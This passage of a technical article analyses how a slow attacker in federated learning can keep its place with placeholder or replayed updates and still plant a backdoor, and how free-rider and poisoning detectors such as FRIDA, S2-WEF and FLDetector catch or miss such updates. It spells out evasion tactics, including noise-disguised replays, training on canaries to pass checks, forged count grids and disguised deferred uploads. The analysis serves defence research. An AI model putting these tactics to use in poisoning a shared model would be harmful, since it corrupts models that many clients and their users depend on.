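Staying silent is riskier for an attacker when the server records participation. Maric and Abbas recommend that servers track how often each client takes part and limit the weight of clients whose participation differs markedly from the honest pattern. Other servers might select unreliable clients less often or remove them. Some semi-asynchronous servers put silent clients at a disadvantage even without such a rule. In the design that Pang and colleagues attack, the server sends the newest global model only to clients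 whose updates it has just used, so a silent client must keep working from an old one.

Even on a strict server, an attacker may need few placeholders. A client on the invented server has about 25 turns in 500 rounds, with an average of 40 minutes between them, and the attack takes five minutes. At nearly every turn, the attacker can therefore send the poisoned update it started at the previous one. It has nothing ready at its first turn, or when the server selects it in two consecutive rounds, which happens after about one turn in twenty. It therefore has nothing ready at about two of its 25 turns. If the server removes clients after one missed deadline, the attacker must send a placeholder at its first turn to stay in, but it hardly needs placeholders if the server tolerates three or four missed deadlines.

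The attacker could also fill a gap with an honest update. Training honestly for 60 seconds before starting the attack would delay the poisoned update, but that makes little difference if the next turn is 40 minutes away. The server would then receive a fresh, honest update that no test for replays could flag. A replayed placeholder is mainly useful to a client that can't train honestly in time, because it is a fake client without data or its hardware is too slow.

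Placeholders matter most when a client takes part in every round, as organisations often do. If a poisoned update takes 300 seconds to compute and a new round starts every 120 seconds, a slow client can deliver one in at most two rounds out of five, and sending nothing in the other three would be conspicuous. Training honestly in every round would take up half the machine's time and increase the time needed for each poisoned update from 300 seconds to 600, so replaying old updates instead would roughly double the rate of attack. However, organisations are also the clients most likely to have fast servers, and a client that can compute poisoned updates three times as fast doesn't need placeholders.

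At the other extreme, a phone in a very large network will probably get only one turn. It would then never send its deferred upload, and sending a placeholder would waste that turn. The attacker would need either many clients that share their work or hardware fast enough to finish in the first round.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have tested the three responses together, and no known published attack paper proposes combining them. The case that a slow attacker can stay in training rests on how servers work and on arithmetic like that above.

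Attack papers that discuss running time mostly treat it as something to keep low or as a limitation to acknowledge. *FTA* presents its small overhead as evidence that the attack is practical. *Sniper Backdoor* (2022) acknowledges that an attacker without enough time and computing power may be unable to carry out its attack, which also requires a malicious server.

Replay is also discussed on its own, mainly in work on defences. Zhang, Jin and colleagues name it as a threat that their random numbers counter. *SENTINEL* (2026) defines a "delay attack", in which a participant submits values from several steps earlier, but the paper covers a different kind of training, where each machine handles one part of a single model.

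Chen and colleagues' simulations come closest to testing attacks under realistic time pressure. They gave weaker devices fewer training passes, made the server more likely to reject clients with poor connections, and selected clients at random. Several attacks that had looked strong under ideal conditions became unstable, lost effectiveness or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. This counts against assuming that attackers can easily adapt. But the experiments also changed how the data was spread across clients, so they don't isolate the effect of timing.

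A direct test would run the same slow attack under a fixed deadline, with and without each server response, and count the poisoned updates the server accepts. BackFed's client timeout would provide the deadline, and BackFed can also track how long each client trains.

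## Whether a server can recognise a replayed update

A placeholder arrives before the deadline, so the server can detect it only by examining its contents. Research on that problem began with free-riders, clients that send fabricated updates to obtain the model or a reward without training. Lin, Du and Liu introduced them to the field in *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019). Their free-rider has no suitable data, or wants to save computing time, and makes up an update from the models the server has sent it. The incentive to do this is greatest where data are scarce. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi point out in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2021) that a model trained on exclusive medical data may have a very high commercial value.

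A slow attacker can send the same kinds of fake update as a free-rider, and a server can use the same tests to look for them. But the attacker and the free-rider have different goals, so the results on free-riders apply only partly to slow attackers.

### Where the comparison with free-riders fails

A free-rider wants the final model to be good, so its fake updates have to be nearly harmless. Fraboni and colleagues prove that training can still converge when free-riders take part. A slow attacker only wants to keep the client's place until a poisoned update is ready. Its placeholder updates can disturb the training a little, so it can add more noise to them than a free-rider would.

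The slow attacker also sends far fewer fakes than a free-rider. Lin and colleagues assume that a free-rider fakes every update, since a client without data can never train. On the invented server, a free-rider would send about 25 fakes in 500 rounds, whereas the slow attacker may need only two placeholders. Suppose a detector catches one fake in five, independently each time. It would have a 99.6 percent chance of catching the free-rider at least once, but only a 36 percent chance of catching the slow attacker.

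Many slow attackers have real data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes anonymous free-riders, which lack data or computing power, from selfish ones, which have both but don't use them. Fake clients on a rented machine are like anonymous free-riders, while a hijacked phone or hospital server is more like a selfish one, because it can train honestly in some rounds and build up a normal record. Most early detectors were designed for clients that never train.

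### What a client can send instead of training

As before, w(t) is the global model at the start of round t, and Δ_k is client k's update. The table lists the main kinds of fake update.

| What the client sends | The resulting update | What the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| The global model, unchanged | 0 | Only the current model |
| The current model plus its change since an earlier round | w(t) − w(t−1), if it has the previous model | Two global models |
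| Either of these with random noise | Noise, or w(t) − w(t−1) + noise | The same |
| Its own old update | Δ_k from an earlier round | An update it has computed before |

A server that sees individual updates can recognise when a client returns the model unchanged, because the update is exactly zero. Fraboni and colleagues call this plain free-riding and say the server can easily detect it. They then add noise to the returned model to imitate the randomness of real training, so the update consists only of noise.

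The difference between two global models is a better imitation of an honest update. Under plain averaging, w(t) − w(t−1) is the average of the previous round's updates, so it points in the direction honest clients have just moved the model. Lin and colleagues expect such a fake to pass most checks that look for a drop in accuracy on test data. If two clients send it unaltered in the same round, their updates are identical, but the attacker can remove that clue by adding separate noise to each copy.

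However, the copied difference may be shorter than an honest update. If 50 updates of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 14 percent (1/√50) as long as each of them. Lin and colleagues saw a related effect when they gave each client only one or two kinds of handwritten digit. Averaging had evened out the values in the copied difference, so they varied less than those in the honest updates.

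Infrequent selection can have the opposite effect. A client on the invented server waits an average of 20 rounds between turns, so the difference between the last two models it received covers about 20 steps of training. That difference is 20 times the length of one step if all the steps point the same way, and about 4.5 times if they are unrelated. When Lin and colleagues let 20 free-riders among 100 clients take part only in randomly chosen rounds, the fake updates varied much more than honest ones, and their detector found all 20 free-riders.

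An attacker who controls 100 of the 1,000 clients has less of a problem, because those clients can share the models they receive and together hold almost every version.

There is no published test of the free-rider detectors described below against a client that resends its own old update. A slow attacker with a real device may have many such updates to resend, unlike a free-rider without data, which has none.

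### Harmless placeholders and harmful ones

Zero updates shrink the global step. If five of the 50 updates in a round are zero, the server still divides by 50, so the global model moves only 90 percent as far as it would have with the other 45 alone. A copy of the last global step pushes the model slightly further in the direction it was already going. This resembles momentum, a standard technique in which each training step includes part of the previous one.

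In experiments with five honest clients, Fraboni and colleagues measured how much free-riders slow training. When free-riders claimed to hold half of the training data, the model's error fell only slightly more slowly than without them. When they claimed 90 percent, the model converged extremely slowly, although its accuracy on a text-prediction task still ended close to normal because it had reached that level early on. Fraboni and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the model converges on average to the one the honest clients would have trained alone. The final result varies more between training runs as the free-riders' share grows.

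Replaying an honest update mostly wastes a slot in the round, though it does a little more harm if the model has changed since the client computed the update. Replaying a poisoned update does more damage because the server adds the same harmful change to the model again. A client that sends it in five rounds contributes five times as much in that direction as a client that sends it once. Norm clipping does not limit this total, because it applies to each update separately. How much of the harm remains depends on how far the global model has moved in the meantime and how much of it honest clients undo between rounds.

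The distinction matters when a server decides how many false alarms to accept. Missing a poisoned replay does immediate damage, whereas missing a harmless placeholder does little damage until the poisoned update arrives. The poisoned replay may also be easier to recognise, because the server received the original and could have stored it.

### The trade-off between similarity and length

A server can detect an exact copy by comparing updates number by number. Honest clients train on randomly ordered batches, so even a client with unchanged data would practically never produce the same millions of numbers twice. An attacker can evade this check by adding noise to the replayed update, so the server needs a similarity measure that tolerates small changes.

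The usual one is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two updates. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the copied update u has length 1 and the noise n has length r. Random noise in a space with millions of dimensions is almost exactly at right angles to any given update, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the noisy copy:

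length of u + n = √(1 + r²)

The part of the noisy copy that lies along u still has length 1, so

similarity to the original = 1 ÷ √(1 + r²)

With r = 0.5, the similarity is 1 ÷ √1.25 = 0.89, and the length grows by 12 percent. With r = 1, the similarity is 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71, and the length grows by 41 percent. If the server has two noisy copies but not the original, it can compare the copies with each other. Their similarity is 1 ÷ (1 + r²), because each contains independent noise.

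| Noise length r | Similarity to the original | Length | Similarity of two noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.20 |

Adding more noise to a replayed update hides the copy better but also makes it longer. A detector can test both the copy's angle to the original and its length. The length test is weaker, because a client can shrink the whole update back to a normal length without changing that angle. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) tested a published free-rider strategy that scales its fakes this way. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the fakes matched honest updates in both length and spread.

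Shrinking the copy doesn't reduce the proportion of it that is noise, though. With r = 2, noise makes up four fifths of the squared length. The server can then look for updates that resemble noise more than training, without having to find the original. The hardest cases are probably updates that are too noisy to be obvious copies but still contain enough real training to look normal.

The threshold for recognising a replayed update depends on how similar honest updates already are, since they come from clients that are all trying to improve the same model. If honest updates were unrelated random vectors, even a similarity of 0.45 would be overwhelming evidence of copying. Two such vectors with 11 million numbers each, the number of parameters in ResNet-18, would typically have a similarity of about 0.0003.

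### How similar an honest client's updates are

In *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) judge each client against its own history because, they argue, honest clients' models can differ widely when their data differ. An honest client trains on much the same data each time, so its successive updates probably resemble one another more than they resemble other clients' updates. High similarity between two clients' updates would therefore be more suspicious than the same similarity between two updates from one client.

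One part of the defence checks whether a client is really training by monitoring the angle between its successive updates, because a client that invents a new update each round doesn't move steadily towards a goal. A client that resends its own update would appear perfectly steady, so a replay could pass this check as unusually consistent training. Another part removes clients whose performance on a small set of test data does not improve. That might catch a client that kept resending one update for many rounds, but probably not one that did so twice.

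A server can't work out from this reasoning how similar an honest client's successive updates normally are. The similarity presumably depends on the network, the number of local passes, how far training has progressed and how long the client waits between turns. An operator could measure it in a trial with clients known to be honest. If their successive updates normally had a similarity of 0.3, a value of 0.89 would stand out, but if the normal range extended to 0.8, the server could detect a copy only if it had been lightly altered.

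These comparisons also require the server to store past updates. One update for an 11-million-parameter network takes up 44 megabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping the latest update from each of 1,000 clients would take 44 gigabytes, and keeping all 25 from each client would take about 1.1 terabytes. Some detectors compress the updates first. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) reduces each update to 128 numbers before passing it to a detector that follows clients over time.

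The same paper shows how such a record becomes harder to use when clients are rarely selected. The detector needs an entry for every client in every round, so the experimenters filled each missed round with a copy of the client's most recent update. On the invented server, about 19 of every 20 entries would be such copies. A replayed update would look identical to them, and the detector might treat it as normal. A server that looks for replays has to distinguish missed rounds from real submissions in its record.

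### STD-DAGMM and the first free-rider tests

Lin and colleagues' detector, STD-DAGMM, compares only the updates within one round. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each update to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. The detector combines the compressed version, two measures of how much the reconstruction differs from the original, and the standard deviation of the values in the update. A statistical model then learns which combinations are common, and the server treats the rarest as suspicious.

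The test used handwritten digits and 100 clients, one of them a free-rider. A plain autoencoder failed to detect a fake update made of small random numbers. It reconstructed the fake better than any honest update, apparently because the fake varied so little. The complete detector clearly separated fake updates from honest ones, even when the free-rider added noise to a copied difference so that its standard deviation looked normal.

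When 20 of the 100 clients were free-riders, a threshold could no longer separate all the fake updates from all the honest ones, and performance fell further as the free-riders' share grew. The detector also keeps no history of individual clients, so it can't recognise a replayed update. An old honest update would probably look as normal as it did when it was new.

Recasens and colleagues later tested STD-DAGMM on colour photographs, with much worse results. They measured performance by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged clients that really are free-riders) and recall (the share of free-riders that are flagged). A perfect detector scores 1. With 40 free-riders among 100 clients, STD-DAGMM scored between 0.00 and 0.05, depending on the kind of fake. It was also the slowest method they timed, taking 16.6 seconds of server time per round, while each of their own methods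 took less than three.

### Looking for evidence of real training

FRIDA, a system by Recasens and colleagues, repurposes privacy attacks, which are methods for inferring something about the data behind an update. It uses them to look for evidence that the client trained, rather than to check whether the update is unusual.

Two of its tests use canaries, which are labelled examples that the server sends out with the model. Each client trains on them after training on its own data. One test measures how well each returned model predicts the canaries' labels. The other checks whether the update's direction is closer to the direction in which the canaries would have pushed the model than to the direction for examples the client never received. If it isn't, the server flags the client.

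The server chooses new canaries every round, which should make these tests effective against all the fakes in the table. An update from an earlier round can't reflect training on examples the server had not yet sent. Hardware attestation uses fresh random numbers in a similar way, but canaries need no special hardware.

The other two tests use changes to the network's last layer to estimate the mix of labels in a client's data. The consistency test compares the current estimate with the estimate from the client's previous update. Estimates for honest clients fluctuate, and those for free-riders generally changed less in the experiments. The diversity test checks whether a client's estimated mix is just a blend of the average client's mix and an even mix of all labels, as expected if the client copied the global step and added noise.

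The table gives F1 scores for detecting free-riders that added noise to the last global step. The 100 clients had similar data. The bottom row gives the calculated score for flagging every client.

| Detector | 10 free-riders | 20 free-riders | 40 free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries, direction | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Canaries, prediction error | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Label mix, consistency | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
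| Label mix, diversity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Length of the update | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| STD-DAGMM | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Flagging every client | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The canary test for direction keeps its accuracy because it evaluates each client separately. The other tests detect outliers, and 40 similar fake updates among 100 are no longer outliers. With that many fakes, several of these tests did little better than flagging every client, and some did worse.

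Uneven data are a more serious problem. In a smaller test with eight clients and one free-rider, the direction test scored 0.86 when the clients had similar photographs and 0.34 when their mixes of labels differed strongly. The consistency test fell from 0.90 to 0.20, below the 0.22 that the server would get by flagging all eight clients. The diversity test scored highest with strongly differing mixes, at 0.66, and on CIFAR-100 it identified the free-rider perfectly under the same conditions.

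The tests can also fail under local differential privacy, in which honest clients limit the size of their updates and add noise before uploading them, to hide details of their data. Even at the weakest privacy setting in the experiments, the two canary tests scored no more than 0.25 with one free-rider among eight clients. Recasens and colleagues conclude that the label-mix tests remain effective under such noise, but this holds only for some kinds of fake. Against free-riders that copied the last global step, the diversity test scored only between 0.16 and 0.39, and the consistency test about 0.6.

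A slow attacker could also train on the canaries. Recasens and colleagues tested a free-rider that trained only on canaries. The direction test could no longer distinguish it from an honest client, but the prediction-error test still could. Training on the canaries would add little work. In the researchers' default set-up, a client makes three passes over 100 canaries, so it processes 300 examples. A client that makes five passes over 2,000 examples of its own processes 10,000, so if that takes 60 seconds, the canaries would take about two.

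A client that added fresh training on the canaries to an old update would be harder to detect than the free-rider in that experiment, because the update would also contain real training on the client's data. The update would probably pass the diversity test too, since its label mix would be genuine. The consistency test might flag it because the mix had hardly changed, but only if honest clients' estimates reliably fluctuate more.

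The canary tests also need a set of clean labelled examples, which the server in this threat model doesn't have. Recasens and colleagues set aside a representative sample for this purpose. The label-mix tests can use examples generated from random noise, so they fit the threat model better.

### Simulating the fake on the server

Free-riders copy global models that the server sent out, so the server can work out what a copy would look like. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) presents S2-WEF, a detector based on this idea. The detector is meant for groups of organisations and covers clients that start honestly and fake their updates later.

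Each client sends its update along with a grid of counts for the network's second-to-last layer. For each weight in that layer, the grid records the number of training steps in which the weight changed by more than the average amount. Real training produces a range of counts. A client that copies the difference between two global models has no training steps to count, so it has to invent the grid.

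The server subtracts the previous global model from the current one and works out the grid that a copying client would send. It then gives each client two scores, one for how closely its grid resembles this simulated grid and one for how far it differs from the other clients' grids. The server clusters the clients using both scores to look for a suspicious group. It excludes that group's updates for the round only if at least half the group's members also exceed the threshold for one of the scores.

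The detector needs both scores. In tests on CIFAR-10, the comparison with other clients caught every fake made by adding noise to the unchanged model, while the resemblance score caught none. On Adult, a table of income data, the resemblance score caught 99.6 percent of the fakes made by camouflaging a copy of the last global step, while the comparison with other clients caught none. Nakamura notes that adding more noise makes a copied step less like the simulated one, so the detector then relies on the comparison with other clients.

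The main experiments used ten clients, one of which began sending fake updates in the third round. Across 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and type of fake, the detector's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in all but one, where it was 0.861. An earlier detector that also used grids of counts scored 0.000 on CIFAR-10 with uneven data when the free-rider copied the last global step.

That earlier detector originally added up each client's grids over all rounds, so two honest rounds at the start were enough to make later fakes very hard to detect. S2-WEF evaluates each round separately. In one experiment, a different randomly chosen client sent the fake each round, and S2-WEF still scored 0.958 on Adult and 0.990 on CIFAR-10. This is the closest published test to a slow attacker that sends only occasional placeholders, and the result is encouraging.

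False alarms are more of a concern when there are no free-riders. In that case, S2-WEF flagged honest clients 8.8 percent of the time on Adult and 9.7 percent on CIFAR-10. With ten clients, that is nearly one wrongly excluded update per round. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1 percent with the detector and 90.3 percent without it. But if the server permanently removed clients after one alarm, hardly any would be left at the end of the 80 rounds.

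The detector also relies on a grid that the client itself computes. Nakamura acknowledges that a client could first train honestly, learn what normal grids look like and then forge them. Choosing the layer at random would make this harder. A client that resends its own old update could even more simply send the real grid from when it computed that update. The grid wouldn't resemble a copied global step, and it would look like other honest grids, so S2-WEF would be unlikely to flag it. To catch such a client, the server would have to store earlier grids and compare them with new ones.

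### Predicting a client's next update

*FLDetector* (2022) does use each client's past. It was designed to detect poisoned updates, and it predicts what a client should send from what it sent last time:

predicted update = client's last update + H × change in the global model

H is an estimate of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the direction of training changes as the model changes. The server measures how far each client's update is from the predicted one, averages this distance over several past rounds, and treats clients with large averages as suspicious.

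This method is poorly suited to finding replays. If a client resends its last update exactly, the update's distance from the prediction is the length of H × the change in the global model. Late in training, the model changes little between rounds, so this distance may be small. An honest client's new update also differs from the prediction because of randomly ordered batches and errors in the estimate of H, so a replay could look less suspicious than honest training. To catch replays, the server would also need to flag updates that are too close to the prediction.

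FLDetector has also performed poorly on the task it was designed for. When Dao and colleagues tested it in BackFed, six of every ten updates it discarded came from honest clients (40 percent precision), and it let through four of every five malicious ones (20 percent recall). The fixed trigger still worked on 51.9 percent of inputs, not much less than under plain averaging.

The detector's precision and recall were identical for all five attacks, although the attacks differ greatly, so it may have been detecting something other than the poisoning, such as differences between the clients' data. Clients in that test took part in about one round in ten, so the detector also had to base each prediction on an old update.

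*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributed the failure of such defences to differences in clients' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that detectors in general often misclassify honest clients.

*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) identifies two specific weaknesses in FLDetector. FLDetector uses one matrix H for all clients, which can't fit them all if their data differ strongly. It also averages its scores over time, so a client that has behaved honestly for many rounds can send a malicious update without its average rising much. A slow attacker that trains honestly between poisoned updates would benefit from this averaging.

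The paper's own detector, FLANDERS, treats the updates as a time series and flags departures from the expected pattern. It identified all the malicious clients and no honest ones in every setting except under one type of attack. But the attacks tested were extreme attacks on the model's accuracy, and there is no obvious reason why a detector designed to find sudden changes would flag an update that hasn't changed at all.

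### When the server sees only the sum

All these detectors examine individual clients' updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide from the server. Clients mask their updates so that the masks cancel only when the updates are added together. Until then, even a zero update looks like random numbers. Lin and colleagues warned in 2019 that secure aggregation would make free-riders hard to detect and might require new cryptography.

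The server can learn very little from the sum. It knows the last global step and could look for a copy of it in the sum, but honest clients tend to push the model in a similar direction. It can't look for a client's old update because it never saw the original. In a round with 50 clients, a single placeholder changes the sum by about as much as adding or removing one honest client.

The server's record of who answered and when doesn't help it recognise a replayed update, because the attacker sends placeholders to make that record look normal. Canaries don't help much either. The server can measure whether the combined model has learned them, but if 49 of 50 clients trained on them, it can't identify the one that didn't.

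Recasens and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two servers. One knows the clients' identities, and the other receives the updates in shuffled order without names. The second server can then test each update, but this requires one extra transfer of all the updates per round. The scheme protects clients less than secure aggregation does, because a server still sees each update, which can reveal something about the client's data.

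Shuffling also prevents the server from linking a client's updates across rounds. FLDetector and the consistency test need that link, so they would work only if each client kept a lasting pseudonym. Canary tests and the label-mix test for diversity would still work. The second server could still find replays by comparing every new update with all those it had stored. In the last round, the invented server would compare 50 new updates with up to 25,000 old ones, which is up to 1.25 million comparisons. It would need far fewer if it first compressed the updates.

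Another approach is to add up the updates in small groups and test the totals. Recasens and colleagues say such schemes usually identify misbehaving clients less accurately. Smaller groups make a fake easier to find, but each total then reveals more about the honest clients in it.

Attestation and cryptographic audits can avoid this conflict in principle, because they can check the computation before the update is added to the others. A signed log that includes the round's random number would show that the update is fresh without revealing the update to the server. The protocol would also have to guarantee that the masked update is the one the log describes. Otherwise, a client could train honestly for the log and submit a different update.

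## How much harm a late poisoned update can still do

Suppose the server accepts the slow attacker's placeholders and, some rounds later, the poisoned update. The attacker computed that update from w(t), but the server adds it to a newer model. The delay usually weakens the update, because the global model has changed and because some servers give old updates less weight. The remaining harm depends mainly on how long the update is delayed and how far the model moves in that time.

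### How long the update waits

A client on the hypothetical server has a 5 percent chance of selection per round, so it waits 20 rounds on average, but individual waits vary a lot. The chance that it is still waiting after n rounds is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below one half at 14 rounds. About one wait in ten lasts longer than 45 rounds, or 90 minutes.

Malicious clients that share their work wait fewer rounds for the server to pick one of them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls this cooperation between earlier and later participants cross-update collusion. With ten malicious clients, the chance that the server picks at least one in a given round is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, so it does so about every 2.5 rounds.

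The 300-second attack in the earlier timeline starts in round t and finishes during round t+2, the first round in which a client can deliver the poisoned update. The average staleness on delivery is therefore the average wait plus one.

| Malicious clients among 1,000 | Average wait | Average staleness on delivery | Malicious share of all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 rounds | 21 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.5 rounds | 3.5 | 1% |
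| 100 | 1 round | 2 | 10% |

Poisoned updates are much fresher when the attacker controls ten malicious clients instead of one. Increasing the number to 100 makes little difference to the age of the updates, but lets the attacker send ten times as many updates.

Clients wait longer to be selected in larger networks. *XFED* (2026), a study of attacks by malicious clients that do not cooperate, simulates 10,000 clients and selects 1 percent of them per round. A client therefore waits 100 rounds on average, and a malicious client cannot have another client deliver its update sooner.

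### Why an old update loses force

The attacker designed its update for w(t) and has not tested it on the model the server adds it to. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists this level of access separately as "stale whitebox", meaning that an attacker can inspect only an old version of the model.

A convergence proof by Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, a defence for asynchronous servers, shows which quantities matter. They prove that training settles down to within a certain error, and the part of the error that comes from delay is proportional to

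L² × η² × τ_max² × G²

Here η is the server's step size, G limits the typical length of an update, τ_max is the greatest staleness, and L measures how quickly the best direction of training changes as the model moves. The model moves by at most about η × G with each new version, and so by at most about τ × η × G over τ versions. The direction a client should have taken therefore changes by at most about L × τ × η × G. The proof uses the square of that change.

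Raising the staleness τ from 2 to 20 multiplies this term by 100 in the worst case, where every step points the same way. If the steps are unrelated, the distance between the client's starting model and the server's current one grows only with the square root of τ, so its square grows tenfold. The theorem describes the error in honest training, not the success of an attack. A poisoned update has a different aim, but it also comes from a model that the server has since changed, so this distance matters in the same way.

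Other clients also dilute the update. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) describe how the updates of many other users quickly drown out a single attacker's. On the invented server, a poisoned update counts for one fiftieth of its round, and honest clients then keep training the model on clean data. A prompt update is diluted in the same way, so lateness adds to the dilution only if the attacker gets fewer updates in. Wen and colleagues also show that attacks work better when the attacker anticipates other users' updates. In principle, an attacker that expects a delay could allow for some of the honest training that will happen before its update arrives.

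The server's learning rate is the fraction of the average update that it applies to the model. Dao and colleagues found that a fixed-trigger backdoor took hold faster at a higher rate, but also faded faster once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor developed slowly and lasted longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6. At a high rate, the model moves further before a late update arrives, but the update also changes the model more when the server applies it.

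### When the model hardly moves

Delay weakens an attack least near the end of training, when honest updates largely cancel out. *Poison Egg* (Tsutsui, Kaneko and Takamaeda-Yamazaki, 2024) describes this cancellation as the premise of model replacement, the attack that *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced. If the honest updates add up to almost nothing, a single enlarged update determines how the model changes.

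Suppose the attacker wants to replace w(t) with a poisoned model w_p and enlarges its update enough to survive averaging. If the server adds the update τ rounds late, and the honest updates in that round cancel out, the result is

w(t+τ) + (w_p − w(t)) = w_p + (w(t+τ) − w(t))

The new model misses the attacker's target by exactly the distance the global model has moved since round t. Early in training, that distance may be large enough to ruin the backdoor. Near convergence it is small, and an update 20 rounds old may work almost as well as a fresh one. Individual honest updates can still be large at that stage, especially if clients have very different data, but they mostly cancel out.

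An attacker that needs only one upload can choose when to make it. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, note that model replacement should start once the global model is close to convergence. Slow computation also hurts the attacker least at that point, so a server can't rely on delay to stop this attack. Norm clipping is more useful, since it reduced the success of a one-off replacement on CIFAR-10 to zero in BackFed.

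The model also has less time to recover from a poisoned update that arrives late. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that attackers did most damage when many malicious clients took part late in training, and that the model could recover considerably within a few rounds if their number fell sharply. After the last round, there is no more honest training to reduce the damage. However, if a slow attacker with one client starts computing 20 rounds before the final round, there is a 38 percent chance that the server never selects it again before training ends.

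### How servers discount stale updates

Many servers that accept late updates multiply each one by a weight that falls with its staleness. A common choice is

weight = (1 + τ)^(−a)

where a larger a gives a steeper discount. With a = 0.5, an update with τ = 2 has a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.58, and one with τ = 20 has a weight of 1/√21, or about 0.22. The table adds the honest and slow clients from the earlier comparison of servers, which took 80 and 400 seconds.

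| Update | τ | Weight with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions late | 2 | 0.58 |
| Twenty versions late | 20 | 0.22 |
| Honest client, buffer of 10 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Slow client, buffer of 10 | 24 | 0.20 |
| Honest client, asynchronous server | 49 | 0.14 |
| Slow client, asynchronous server | 245 | 0.06 |

Honest updates are also stale on these servers, so the slow client loses less influence relative to honest clients than its own weight suggests. On both servers, it has about 45 percent of an honest client's weight. If the server takes a weighted average of a buffer with one slow poisoned update and nine honest ones, the poisoned update makes up 4.7 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent with equal weights.

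That percentage matters because, according to a theorem in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020), the damage depends on the attackers' share of the total weight and on how far they distort their updates. An attacker whose weight is discounted could therefore compensate by distorting its updates more. But drastically different updates are easier to detect, according to the same paper.

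Other servers weight late updates differently. The server in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) multiplies them by 1/τ, or 0.5 for τ = 2, and rejects any update that does not start from one of the five latest models. *FedASMU* (2023) adjusts each device's weighting during training to improve the global model. *FedStaleWeight* (2024) estimates how stale each client's updates usually are and gives more weight to those with staler updates, so that fast clients don't dominate. This rule could give a habitually slow attacker more influence.

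It also makes a difference whether the server adds an old update to its model or mixes in the client's whole trained model. Gao and colleagues describe a server that adds the update. FedASMU mixes the models, which for an update Δ computed τ versions ago gives

(1 − α) × w(t+τ) + α × (w(t) + Δ) = w(t+τ) + α × Δ − α × (w(t+τ) − w(t))

The last term reverses a fraction α of the progress made since version t. A stale model can therefore set training back slightly even if its own update is harmless.

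All these discounts depend on the server knowing an update's true age, so they limit only attackers that are openly late. If an attacker holds an update back and presents it as fresh (a deferred upload), the server sets τ = 0 and gives it full weight. The update is then weaker only to the extent that the model has moved.

### One upload or many

For a repeated attack, delay matters less than how often the server selects a malicious client. As calculated earlier, a slow client with about 25 turns in 500 rounds has a poisoned update ready on all but about two of those turns. These updates are stale, but they arrive almost as often as those from a fast attacker with the same number of clients.

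A simple model shows why frequency is important. Suppose each upload adds one unit of strength to a backdoor, and honest training removes a fraction f of the current strength every round. If uploads arrive every n rounds, the strength just after an upload eventually reaches

1 ÷ (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

| Rounds between uploads | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

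The backdoor hardly builds up with one upload every 20 rounds, roughly the rate of a lone client, but becomes two to five times as strong with one every 2.5 rounds, the rate for ten clients. A staleness discount reduces the effect of each upload, and therefore every figure in the table, by the same proportion.

An experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in 2023 fits this pattern. Their attack poisons only the few layers of a network that matter most for a backdoor. With 100 clients, ten of them taking part in each round, the attack worked when 2 percent of clients were malicious, or one poisoned update every five rounds. It failed at 1 percent, or one every ten rounds. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that averaging with honest updates may have neutralised the backdoor.

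Every poisoned update in that experiment was fresh, so the attack's failure isn't direct evidence about staleness. It does suggest that long gaps between uploads can defeat an attack. But lowering the number of malicious clients also lowered their share of all updates, and the test can't separate the effect of longer gaps from that of a smaller share. The server also used the FLAME and MultiKrum filters, so the result may not apply to plain averaging. On the invented server, ten malicious clients would also contribute 1 percent of the updates, but they would appear in four out of ten rounds.

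One percent is not a general lower limit either. *DOPA* (2025) tests a backdoor attack designed to work from a single client in a network of the same size, again with ten places per round. In larger populations, the malicious share still matters a great deal. When *XFED* raised it from 5 to 20 percent against the SignGuard filter, the damage to the model rose from 22.47 to 73.22 on the paper's measure.

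Infrequent poisoned uploads can produce a more durable backdoor than continuous ones. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studied backdoors in federated surveillance systems, compared continuous with sparse poisoning under plain averaging. After the attacks ended, the backdoor from continuous poisoning took 53 rounds to settle below a 25 percent success rate, while the one from sparse poisoning took 250. In one sparse attack, the backdoor's success rate never settled below 20 percent in the 919 rounds that followed.

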